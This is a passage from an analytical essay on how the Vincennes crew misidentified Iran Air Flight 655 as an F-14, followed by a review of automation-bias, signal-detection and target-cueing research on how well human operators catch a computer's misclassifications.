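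The display also left out the width of the air route. Flight 655 was following an airway 20 nautical miles wide, but the crew had drawn it as a single line, slightly west of the true centre, on the screen in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser. The airliner was between 3 and 4 miles off the centre, well inside the airway. Rogers later gave this offset as one of his reasons for suspicion, because the airliners he had seen before kept to the centre line.

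As on NTDS, altitude was on a separate *character read-out*, which covered only the selected track and also listed its identity, range, bearing and IFF replies. It gave the current altitude as a number, so to see a climb the operator had to remember one number and compare it with a later one. According to the recorded data, Flight 655 was climbing roughly 30 feet a second in the last minute before the launch. Two readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 300 feet, which is easy to notice for someone who keeps the same track selected.

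IFF replies reached the crew by two routes. The main system interrogated air tracks automatically, every minute according to the less redacted copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report, and matched each reply to a track. From Flight 655 it recorded only Mode 3, which both civil and military aircraft use, with the code 6760 that the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned. The identification supervisor also had a separate unit for interrogating aircraft by hand. This unit accepted replies only from a chosen band of distances, its *range gate*. When he selected another track, the gate moved to that track's position but did not follow the track afterwards, so he had to move the gate himself.

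The fourth source was speech. Officers and operators talked over shared headset circuits, and so many people had joined the main one that it was hard to get a message across. Rogers depended heavily on these spoken reports. He did not normally use his own read-out, because he thought his operators were better trained to read one. Someone who heard "F-14" or "descending" over a headset could not tell whether the speaker had just read it from a display or was repeating a colleague.

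### How one IFF reply became an F-14

Standing orders in the Gulf required crews to first mark every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Ten civilian flights were scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day, and the rule would have given all ten the same initial identity as a fighter.

Several people then heard talk of an F-14 on their headsets. They believed it came from the ship's signals-intelligence compartment, but the team there denied making the report. At about 06:50, the identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code, and he announced to all stations that the track "breaks as F-14".

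Fogarty concluded that the reply came from an aircraft other than Flight 655. The supervisor had selected Flight 655 as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the gate. At 300 knots an aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles in that time. The symbol moved towards the ship while the gate stayed on the airfield, where Iran also based military aircraft. Atmospheric conditions that morning bent radio waves along the sea surface, so a reply from an aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship. Fogarty did not establish which aircraft sent it, but named a C-130 transport, an F-4 and an F-14 as candidates. An Iranian C-130 that took off just as the missiles left was sending code 11 in Mode 1, and he thought operators might have confused that with code 1100 in Mode 2.

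The label "F-14" therefore assumed that a military aircraft had sent code 1100, that only F-14s used that code, and that the sender was the aircraft on this track. The first assumption was probably true and the second was plausible, but the third was false. When an operator typed "F-14" into the tag on the large screen, the tag showed everyone the conclusion without indicating that it depended on the position of a gate on one man's console.

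After the announcement, the tactical information coordinator, who managed the tracks, interrogated the aircraft again and got only a Mode 3 reply, but the label did not change. Iranian military aircraft used all the modes, so the crew could discount the missing Mode 2 reply. But if they took one Mode 2 reply as strong evidence for an F-14, they should have taken the failure to get a second as at least some evidence against it.

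Two other crew members later remembered seeing code 1100, one of them on his read-out, although the computer had no Mode 2 reply from this track to display. Their agreement would have sounded like confirmation to anyone who asked around the room, but the recordings support only a single misplaced reply on the separate unit.

The timetable did not help the crew identify Flight 655 either. The flight was due to leave at 09:50 local time but took off at 10:17. The supervisor looked at the schedule when the track appeared. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, another officer asked a sailor to check, and the sailor reported no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the timetable involved two time zones.

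For a while, the crew addressed Flight 655 by two different descriptions at the same time. At 06:51, the operator on the military distress frequency warned an "Iranian fighter", and about a minute later an "Iranian F-14". The operator on the civil distress frequency kept addressing an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft, and nobody reconciled the two descriptions.

One officer saw the track rising slowly at 8,000 to 9,000 feet, jumped up and told Rogers and the air-warfare adviser it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label, and the officer's remark did not change it. The tag had room for "F-14 or airliner?", but the crew had no routine for recording a doubt next to an identity.

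The adviser radioed Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander in Bahrain, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that *Vincennes* intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed, provided that the ship warned it first. His data link was not working, so he had to rely on the adviser's report alone.

### The reported descent

The ship's radar and the altitude in the aircraft's transponder replies both showed that Flight 655 climbed without interruption until the missiles hit it. Some of the altitudes the ship's crew recalled differ widely from the recorded ones.

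| Range in nautical miles | Recorded altitude in feet | Altitude that crew members recalled in feet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 by one operator, 7,700 by another |
| 10, as the missiles left | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling by one operator, 7,800 by another |
| 8, as they hit | 13,500 | 7,000, at a recalled range of 6 miles |

The crew's own radio warnings had accurately given the altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, and anyone who had written them down would have seen a climb. But the tactical information coordinator called out that the aircraft was descending, and the air-warfare adviser passed this to Rogers without looking at the read-out on his own console. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Crist thought the adviser's last report, of a rapid descent towards the ship, may have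 been "pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone was decisive.

The timing of the descent reports is also uncertain. Crowe put the first one 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The coordinator testified that he had reported a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. The aircraft was about 12 miles away at the start of 06:54 and covered a mile roughly every 9.5 seconds, so it would have reached 11 miles a few seconds after Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. If the coordinator remembered the ranges correctly, his reports came too late to influence Rogers. But Rogers listed falling altitude among his reasons, and the adviser recalled hearing such reports during the previous minute, so Rogers probably heard some version of the claim in time.

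Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the recordings and the testimony. They suggested *scenario fulfillment*, in which a person under stress who is sure of what is happening unconsciously changes or rejects information that does not fit. The coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking and expected it to dive, so he perceived and reported a dive. He also thought the officer in charge of the ship's air defence was weak and inexperienced, and took a leading role himself. He was reportedly shouting towards the end.

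This explains why the error matched the crew's fears and why it persisted even though a display contradicted it. But the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and their explanation could fit almost any mistake that agrees with what a person believes. It also doesn't explain where the coordinator's numbers came from. Three others supported his report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have concluded this independently.

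Fogarty offered a simpler possibility, which has received less attention. The coordinator may have read out the range and others may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his read-out himself. His recollection fits this surprisingly well. He remembered 11,000 feet at 15 miles, no change until 11 miles, and then a decline to 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Crist gave the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate at which a range in miles falls if it is misread as thousands of feet. This account at least produces the figures the coordinator gave, though round numbers can agree by chance and he was remembering a very tense minute. It is also compatible with scenario fulfillment, since someone who expects a dive is less likely to question a falling number.

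The other main explanation concerns track numbers. *Vincennes* first reported Flight 655 over the data link as track 4474. The frigate USS *Sides*, which was also tracking the flight, had numbered it 4131, and *Vincennes* adopted that number. The number 4474 then passed to another aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command states as fact that when Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him it was descending at 450 knots, but that the number now belonged to an American jet returning to its carrier over the Gulf of Oman.

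If that is what happened, each person acted reasonably and the track-numbering system caused the error. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats the swap as only one possible explanation to test against the unclassified data in Fogarty's report.

The recorded data offer some support for the idea that the crew confused Flight 655 with another aircraft. At 06:52, an operator on *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered Flight 655 flying at 445 and 450 knots, and the ship's report after the shootdown gave 445, but the airliner never exceeded 385 knots in the recorded data. The crew may have attributed the other aircraft's speed to Flight 655. One operator also said on a headset circuit that "the contact" was losing height, without giving a track number, so listeners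 could not tell which aircraft he meant.

This explanation has two problems. First, track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so by about 06:53:45 at the latest. According to Crowe, the reports reaching Rogers were still correct then, and the coordinator began reporting a descent after that. The swap might explain the earlier remarks about falling altitude, but it fits the coordinator's reports poorly. Second, the legible entries in Fogarty's timeline don't include the exchange about 4474, although censors removed many other entries.

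Fogarty wrote that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the data link. He found that two aircraft had not shared the number 4131, which does not rule out a mistake about which aircraft now held 4474. The U.S. Naval Institute objects instead that Rogers announced his intention to fire before 4474 had reappeared on his screen. This timing weakens Rogers's claim that the second track contributed to his first decision. But he then held his fire at 20 miles, and the confusion could still have affected the decision he made a minute later.

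There is good evidence that the crew's expectations shaped what they reported, and a confusion of range with altitude best explains the coordinator's numbers. The reused track number may also have contributed, but the Naval History and Heritage Command states this with more confidence than the published data support. Each possible cause would need a different fix. Having a separate person confirm the altitude would help counter expectation, stating "range" or "altitude" with each number would prevent confusing the two, and retiring old track numbers for a while would prevent the confusion caused by reusing them.

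The Navy's first public account repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's early statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had wrongly said that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying faster than 500 miles per hour, and that electronic signals indicated an F-14. These claims resembled what people had said in the combat information center, while the data that contradicted them were still on tape.

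### What USS Sides saw

*Sides* was about 18 miles from *Vincennes*. The two ships shared tracks over a data link, so Captain David Carlson of *Sides* saw much the same picture as Rogers. He also heard the *Vincennes* crew call the aircraft an F-14.

Carlson described his reasoning to the U.S. Naval Institute in 1992. He asked whether the aircraft was transmitting radar signals, and it was not. He had his crew point a missile-guidance radar at it, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn back, but this one flew on. Airliners normally have no equipment to detect such a radar. He also saw that the aircraft was slow and climbing, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. He told his crew that it was not a threat.

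The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. But in his own account, he still thought it was an F-14, though a harmless one, and later regretted not questioning the type. Some of his crew read the civil IFF code, concluded that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims, and recalled telling the officer who advised Carlson on tactics. That officer did not remember being told. Carlson learned of their conclusion only after the missiles had hit.

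When Carlson heard that Rogers intended to fire, he went through the evidence again and began to doubt himself. *Vincennes* had the more advanced radar and an intelligence team, so he assumed that Rogers "must know something I don't know". He did not send his assessment. The better radar showed the same climb, and the additional information on *Vincennes* consisted largely of the mistaken IFF reply and the false reports of a descent. *Sides* could have provided an independent check on how people interpreted the data, but a weaker check on the data themselves, because the ships shared tracks.

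The comparison is limited because Carlson was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was on course to pass almost directly over *Vincennes* but not over *Sides*. He had also become a public critic of Rogers by the time he gave his account. But Fogarty's report supports the main points of that account, including Carlson's judgment that the aircraft was no threat. At least one captain looked at a track labelled "F-14" and used its altitude, speed and silence to decide against treating it as an attacker.

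### Which data the crew could reach

The errors fall under all three conditions described at the start, and the same error can fall under different conditions for different people.

| Error | Who relied on it | Where better information was | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 2 reply attached to Flight 655 | Identification supervisor | The gate setting, and the IFF line on a read-out | A step away |
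| "F-14" tag | Captain | The IFF line, once he selected the track | A step away |
| Aircraft seemed off its route | Captain | The published width of the airway | A step away |
| No matching flight found | Air-defence officers | The timetable, but not news of the delay | Partly out of reach |
| Report of a descent | Tactical information coordinator | The altitude on his own read-out | In view |
| Report of a descent | Air-warfare adviser | The read-out in front of him | In view, if he had selected the track |
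| Report of a descent | Captain | His read-out, after he moved it off the boats | A step away |
| Report of an F-14 | Task force commander | Tracks on a data link that was not working | Out of reach |
| Aircraft type | Everyone on *Vincennes* | No sensor on the ship | Out of reach |

Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the adviser that Flight 655 was climbing. This assumes that the adviser had selected the flight on his console, which the recordings do not cover. He was also handling the ship's radio communication with Bahrain for both the air and surface battles, which left him less time to look at his display.

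Crowe wrote that Aegis, the ship's combat system, was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft being tracked", and that people still had to make that judgment. Fogarty likewise found that the radar operators could not tell the size of a contact. Flight 655 carried a weather radar that could have identified the plane, but none of the three American ships in the area picked up a signal from it. *Vincennes* also had no aircraft overhead to identify the plane by sight.

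Crowe's statement is a fair defence of the radar but a weaker one of the display. An operator could label a symbol "F-14" on the large screen even though the system had no way to measure whether the label was correct, and the label looked as definite as the computed course and speed. Crowe himself recommended changes to the displays, including an indicator on the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

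### Would the crew have fired without the F-14 label?

Crowe argued that the F-14 label made little difference. Without it, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". He thought the crew would probably have acted the same way, because Rogers had to treat the aircraft like an F-14 as long as it might be hostile.

Much of the record supports him. Most of the reasons Rogers gave did not depend on the type of aircraft. The aircraft was heading for his ship from an airfield that Iran also used for fighters, it did not answer, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Iranian F-4s had sent no IFF code during a battle in April, so a missing Mode 2 reply would not have cleared the aircraft. The ship's orders described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to be behaving normally, so an airliner could do very little to prove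 that it was one. The F-14 was also an odd choice of attacker, since the intelligence briefing included no known case in which Iran had used one to bomb a ship.

Crowe's argument depends on judging separately whether each mistake was critical, but Fogarty's account connects the mistakes. In Fogarty's opinion, the Mode 2 report convinced the coordinator and the identification supervisor that they were watching an F-14, and the coordinator began to distort the data after that. If he is right, there might have been no report of a descent without the F-14 label. Crowe considers what would have happened without the label but assumes that the descent would still have been reported.

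The label also mattered under the rules for opening fire. According to the less redacted copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report, a crew needed positive identification before it could declare an aircraft hostile and attack, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. Crist wrote that entering the track as an F-14 had created "a positive, authoritative identification". If the track had been labelled only "assumed hostile", Rogers would have had to justify the attack entirely by the aircraft's apparent intent. The strongest signs of hostile intent were its course, its silence and a reported descent that never took place. The request to Less would also have been different, and the F-14 identification was the first reason he gave for agreeing to the attack.

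Crews labelled every aircraft leaving Iran "assumed hostile", including airliners, and had to identify them afterwards. The label did not usually lead to an attack. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, only two of them airliners. Crews could therefore treat the label as provisional, but none of these cases involved an aircraft flying towards a ship in a gun battle, so they do not show what Rogers would have done. Crist ordered the rule corrected, evidently because he thought it went too far.

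Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computer system. That information included the assumed-enemy identity, but also showed a climbing aircraft with a civil code. The evidence better supports the view that the F-14 label made the attack more likely, mainly by changing how the crew interpreted all later information. Crowe could still be right that Rogers would have fired anyway, given how little time he had.

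## How well people catch a wrong classification

On the *Vincennes*, an officer told the captain that the supposed F-14 might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody changed the label. One incident cannot show how often operators catch a wrong classification. Researchers have tried to measure this since at least 1980, using radar and infrared images, cockpit simulators and, more recently, online surveys.

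### What a second judgement adds

Suppose a computer misclassifies 2% of objects and the operator accepts 90% of its errors. Then 1.8% of all objects (0.02 × 0.90) still end up with a wrong label, slightly fewer than the 2% if nobody had checked. If the operator has an independent check that misses 20% of the errors, 0.4% end up with a wrong label.

The operator can also do harm by rejecting labels that were right. If *e* is the computer's error rate, *a* the share of its errors that the operator accepts and *r* the share of its correct labels that the operator rejects, the final error rate is

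$$E = e\,a + (1-e)\,r$$

An operator who catches four in five of the computer's errors but also rejects 5% of its correct labels ends up wrong about 5.3% of objects, compared with 2% for the computer alone. To do better than the computer, the operator would have to reject fewer than about 1.6% of the correct labels. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad and assumes that an operator who rejects a correct label replaces it with a wrong one. The rejection does less damage if the operator instead holds fire and asks for more information.

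An operator who sees only the symbol cannot see the evidence behind it, and so will reject right and wrong labels at the same rate. If 2% of labels are wrong, rejecting 10% of all labels removes errors on 0.2% of objects, leaving errors on 1.8%, and discards correct labels on 9.8%. Cutting errors to 0.4% without any other evidence would mean rejecting 80% of all labels. Accepting every label produces the fewest mistakes, and an operator who learns this from experience is not being lazy. Real screens also show some other information, such as course, speed or a drawn air route, so real operators can probably do somewhat better than chance.

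The error rate can also be low over all objects but high among the labels that lead to an attack. In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks with 10 hostile ones, only 5% of all labels were wrong, but 84% of the "hostile" labels were. An officer who saw only the 59 tracks labeled "hostile" and accepted 90% of the errors would approve attacks on about 45 harmless objects. With the independent check, the officer would approve about 10.

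Accepting a wrong label and rejecting a right one can each lead to a false alarm or a miss, depending on the label.

| Computer's label | Operator accepts it, and it is wrong | Operator rejects it, and it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | False alarm | Miss |
| Harmless | Miss | False alarm |

General distrust of the computer therefore doesn't protect airliners. A crew that distrusts it may fire on one that the computer had labelled correctly.

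### Sensitivity and decision criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates two things that an error rate combines. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart, and the *decision criterion* is how much evidence the person requires before giving one answer instead of the other. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) gives the standard measures, *d′* for sensitivity and *c* for the criterion.

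To apply them to checking, let *H* be the share of wrong labels that the operator rejects and *F* the share of right labels that the operator rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is 0.84. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

An operator who rejects 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones has a *d′* of about 2.5 and a *c* of 0.4. An operator who sees only the symbol and rejects 10% of each has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of 1.3.

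Warning operators to be more suspicious lowers *c* but does not change *d′*. If the operator with the independent check lowers *c* to 0, the share of wrong labels caught rises from 80% to 89%, but the share of right labels rejected more than doubles, from 5% to 11%. The operator with only the symbol would reject more labels, right and wrong alike. To raise *d′*, operators need better evidence or training to read it better.

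The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind is. When 98% of labels are right and all mistakes are equally bad, the operator should reject a label only if the evidence is at least 49 times as likely with a wrong label as with a right one. If accepting a wrong label is 49 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the two factors cancel out and *c* should be 0. At the same error rate, an operator with a *d′* of 2.5 and a *c* of 0.4 behaves as if accepting a wrong label were about 18 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Whether that is too trusting depends on how bad a mistaken attack is compared with a missed missile, which experiments on perception cannot determine.

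### The early studies of automation bias

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied people who had both a computer's advice and the instruments to check it. They distinguished *omission errors*, in which people overlook a problem because the computer gave no alert, from *commission errors*, in which they follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights lasting about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle while watching a map and gauges. Half also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

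Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. When the team published the work in a journal, Aviation Today (2000) reported these results as 41%, 3% and 65%. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed every one. On average, the students with the aid estimated that it was about 82% reliable, well below the actual 94%. They could see correct gauges the whole time, but the joystick task needed most of their attention.

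Students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses to the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid helped them with the 88 ordinary events. If neither group's habits had changed, the aid would have stopped improving overall performance once it failed on about one event in five. That estimate treats all events as equally important, which would be a poor assumption if one involved an airliner.

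Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify doing so. Operators' accounts of how they check are therefore weak evidence of what they do.

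Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference to how well they caught automation errors. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing signs that they had expected but that had not appeared. Two crew members on *Vincennes* likewise "remembered" seeing a military IFF code that had not appeared.

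Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. If two people each followed 65% of wrong instructions independently, both would follow only 42% of them, so a pair in which either person could object should do much better than one person. The crews did not, most likely because both members relied on the same aid, so the second person was not an independent check as defined here.

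In the same experiment, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In a 2010 review, however, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that instructions and practice do not prevent automation bias and that experts show it too. They attributed it largely to attention, because people with several tasks look less often at whatever the computer seems to have covered.

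These studies are about 15 to 30 years old, and the NASA experiments used simple alerting systems in cockpits. The studies show that people often fail to use correct evidence in front of them, even after a warning that the computer can be wrong, but not how often a weapons operator would make this mistake.

### When operators can see the image

Experiments on *target cueing* come closer to a weapons operator's task. A program marks possible targets in an image, and the participant sees both the marks and the image under them.

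See and colleagues showed radar images of the ground to 12 volunteers at an American air base. None had operational experience with radar, although nine had taken part in similar experiments. Every image contained a Scud missile launcher and two other vehicles, and the volunteers had to click on the launcher. Each person saw 180 images with four boxes drawn by a cueing program and the same 180 without them. They could switch the boxes off and could choose an object outside them.

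The volunteers found the launcher 79% of the time, whether or not the images had boxes. Their *d′* was 1.8 in both cases, and they took about the same time. Only their confidence changed, rising from 4.1 to 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 6. At the site with the most scattered trees and bushes, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63% to 62%. An officer who asked the volunteers how sure they were would have received a more reassuring answer, even though they were no more accurate.

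The average hides large differences between good and bad cues.

| Boxes in the image | Launcher found |
|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% |
| None of the four on a vehicle | 71% |
| Two on the launcher and a similar truck | 80% |
| Three on the launcher and both other vehicles | 88% |

See and colleagues concluded that wholly false cues were worse than no cues. They may be right, but the comparison is not quite fair because the 79% without cues covers all 180 images, while the 71% with false cues covers only the 60 in which the program failed to mark any vehicle. Vehicles that the program could not pick out may also have been harder for people to see. The results also varied by site. When all the cues were false, people found the launcher every time on open ground but only 61% of the time along a line of trees, compared with 80% for all images of the tree-line site without cues.

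See and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments. In one from 1986, operators scored 67% both without a radar program and with one that marked three false targets per image, but 90% when the program marked only one false target per image. In a 1990 experiment by Weisgerber and Savage, people identified seven classes of ship in infrared images with suggestions from a program that was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They did better with the suggestions than without them at all three levels. A suggestion that is right half the time is much better than a guess among seven classes, and people can discard some of the wrong suggestions by comparing them with the image, a comparison that operators who see only a symbol cannot make.

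The best evidence on trained military operators in this group comes from a simulator study, *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994), which tested 12 operational Apache attack helicopter pilots. The pilots had to find vehicles in an infrared scene and send a list of targets. In some runs they searched by hand. In others, a program scanned the scene, marked its detections and suggested a category for each. The suggested category was correct for 60% of the objects the program detected. The pilots then looked at the infrared image of each detection and accepted or rejected it. The scenes also contained rocks, a dead tree, a cow and wrecked vehicles, which the program often marked as targets.

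The pilots missed only 42 of 3,095 real targets, and missed no more with the program than without it. The program's label did not bias their judgement of objects that looked nothing like a target. But they accepted some false targets, mostly wrecked vehicles. The averages in the report's appendix imply about 340 false acceptances over 421 runs. Each scene held about 11 harmless objects on average, so the pilots accepted roughly 7% of them. For anyone worried about mistaken attacks, these false acceptances matter more than the very low miss rate.

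The program also introduced omission errors, which operators could not catch by checking its labels because the missed objects had none. More than half of the targets that pilots missed with the program had never appeared on their display. The program had failed to detect them, and the pilots had not opened the part of the scan that contained them. Pilots typically covered from 150 to more than 400 square degrees when they searched by hand, but only 48 to slightly over 100 with the program. They looked mostly around the main group of vehicles because paging through the rest of the scan was slow.

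Conditions in the simulator made the pilots' task easier. The vehicles stood still and contrasted sharply with the background. The pilots could take as long as they needed to review the detections, which was usually several minutes.

### Surveys of aircraft identification

Two recent studies tested friend-or-enemy identification instead, with far more people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden.

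After most answers, a supposed team member offered advice, and participants could change their answers. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was correct, so about half of it was wrong.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the rate depended on their knowledge of and experience with AI. It was an estimated 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge find a balance.

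The curve appears in their data, but the measure does not fully support the interpretation. Switching is an error only if the advice is wrong. People with a lot of background may have switched less because they recognised bad advice (a higher *d′* in signal detection theory) or because they ignored more advice of every kind (a higher *c*), and a switching rate cannot separate the two. Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who is close to guessing to take advice from a source described as well tested.

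Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors, and only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

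The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals include rounds with correct advice, which could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI.

A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training in AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, and the adjustment for this difference may be incomplete.

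The cadets also changed their answers less often overall, at 14% compared with 23% for the public in the summary tables, though the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Someone who rarely changes an answer will rarely follow bad advice, whether or not they can recognise it. But one result suggests that the cadets paid attention to quality. They switched almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between them.

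Kahn and colleagues overlook De Maio and Becker when they call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. More than 30 years earlier, De Maio and Becker tested whether a program's labels biased Army pilots. Kahn and colleagues studied cadets, who are future officers, so their results are better evidence about people entering the army than about current console operators.

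### When people reject a correct classification

*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a computer's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the computer is more reliable. In air defence, this can mean ignoring a correct warning about a missile, or treating an airliner as a threat after the computer has correctly classified it as neutral.

Kahn and colleagues count aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that people reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice, and that cadets do so as often as the public. If this held for weapons operators, efforts to make them more suspicious would address the less common error.

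The published counts do not support such a strong conclusion. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 cases of "aversion" make up almost nine tenths of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets usually identified the aircraft correctly on their own, so correct advice must often have agreed with their first answer, and keeping that answer was not a rejection of the advice.

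If the cadets were right as often in these rounds as in practice, correct advice could have improved their answer in only about 60 rounds. They took it in about 29, so they would have refused help about half the time when they needed it. This rough estimate is still high, and probably higher than the rate at which they gave in to bad advice. The almost equal figures for cadets and the public do not show equal aversion, because the public made more mistakes and so had more chances to turn down a correction.

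Even a true refusal to follow the algorithm's advice has more than one possible explanation. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. Ignoring the algorithm was also sound in this experiment, since about half its advice was wrong. Participants did not know that, but their only evidence that the algorithm was good was a one-sentence description.

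The Navy's inquiry into the *Vincennes* shootdown found that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that the track for Flight 655, a civilian airliner, had the identity "unknown assumed enemy". The crew therefore had no correct classification to reject, although Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion and state that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner. The crew did disregard the correct altitude and civil IFF code, which is a related failure, and they accepted the wrong "F-14" label.

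The same person can therefore make both errors within a few minutes, trusting the "F-14" label but disbelieving the altitude. A scale from aversion to bias cannot describe this operator, whose trust in each output depends on whether it fits what they already believe.

### From the laboratory to a crew in combat

The rates from these experiments do not carry over directly to a warship or a command post, partly because the computers in them were wrong so often. About half of the advice in the surveys was wrong, and Skitka's aid failed at 12 events in 100. Operators of a system that errs in 2% of cases get little practice at catching errors and have many reasons to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. In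 this respect, the experiments may overstate how well people would catch errors in service.

The evidence available to participants supports the same conclusion. Skitka's students had reliable gauges, the Apache pilots had infrared pictures, and the cadets had a view of the aircraft. The harder rounds of the aircraft survey, which completely hid one identifying feature, came closest to showing only a symbol. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their error counts because participants could not verify the answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in these rounds. This small difference is consistent with people relying more on advice when they cannot check it.

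Trained crews have advantages that students and survey participants lack. They know their equipment's recurring faults and the local traffic, and they can ask other people for information. Captain Carlson on *Sides* used this kind of knowledge. But crews also have more to do, superiors waiting for an answer, and a real chance of dying if they hesitate. It is hard to predict whether fear makes people check more or less, and testing it would be unethical. The Apache pilots show that professionals can reject most of a program's false marks when they have a good image and enough time. Professional experience alone does not ensure that people check, however, as the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine show.

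Measuring how often crews accept the computer's errors in service would also take a lot of data. If the true figure is around 90%, an analyst needs about 35 errors to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. At an error rate of 2%, that means collecting about 1,750 classifications and knowing what each target really was. Crews rarely learn this about the distant aircraft they track. The organisers of an exercise can plant false classifications and know the answers, but if they plant enough for reliable statistics, the crew will see far more errors than usual and may start to check more carefully.

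## Checking a classification in seconds

The Apache pilots who rejected most of a program's false marks usually took several minutes to do so. An air-defence crew may have only one minute, and it can estimate beforehand how much time it will have.

### The time budget

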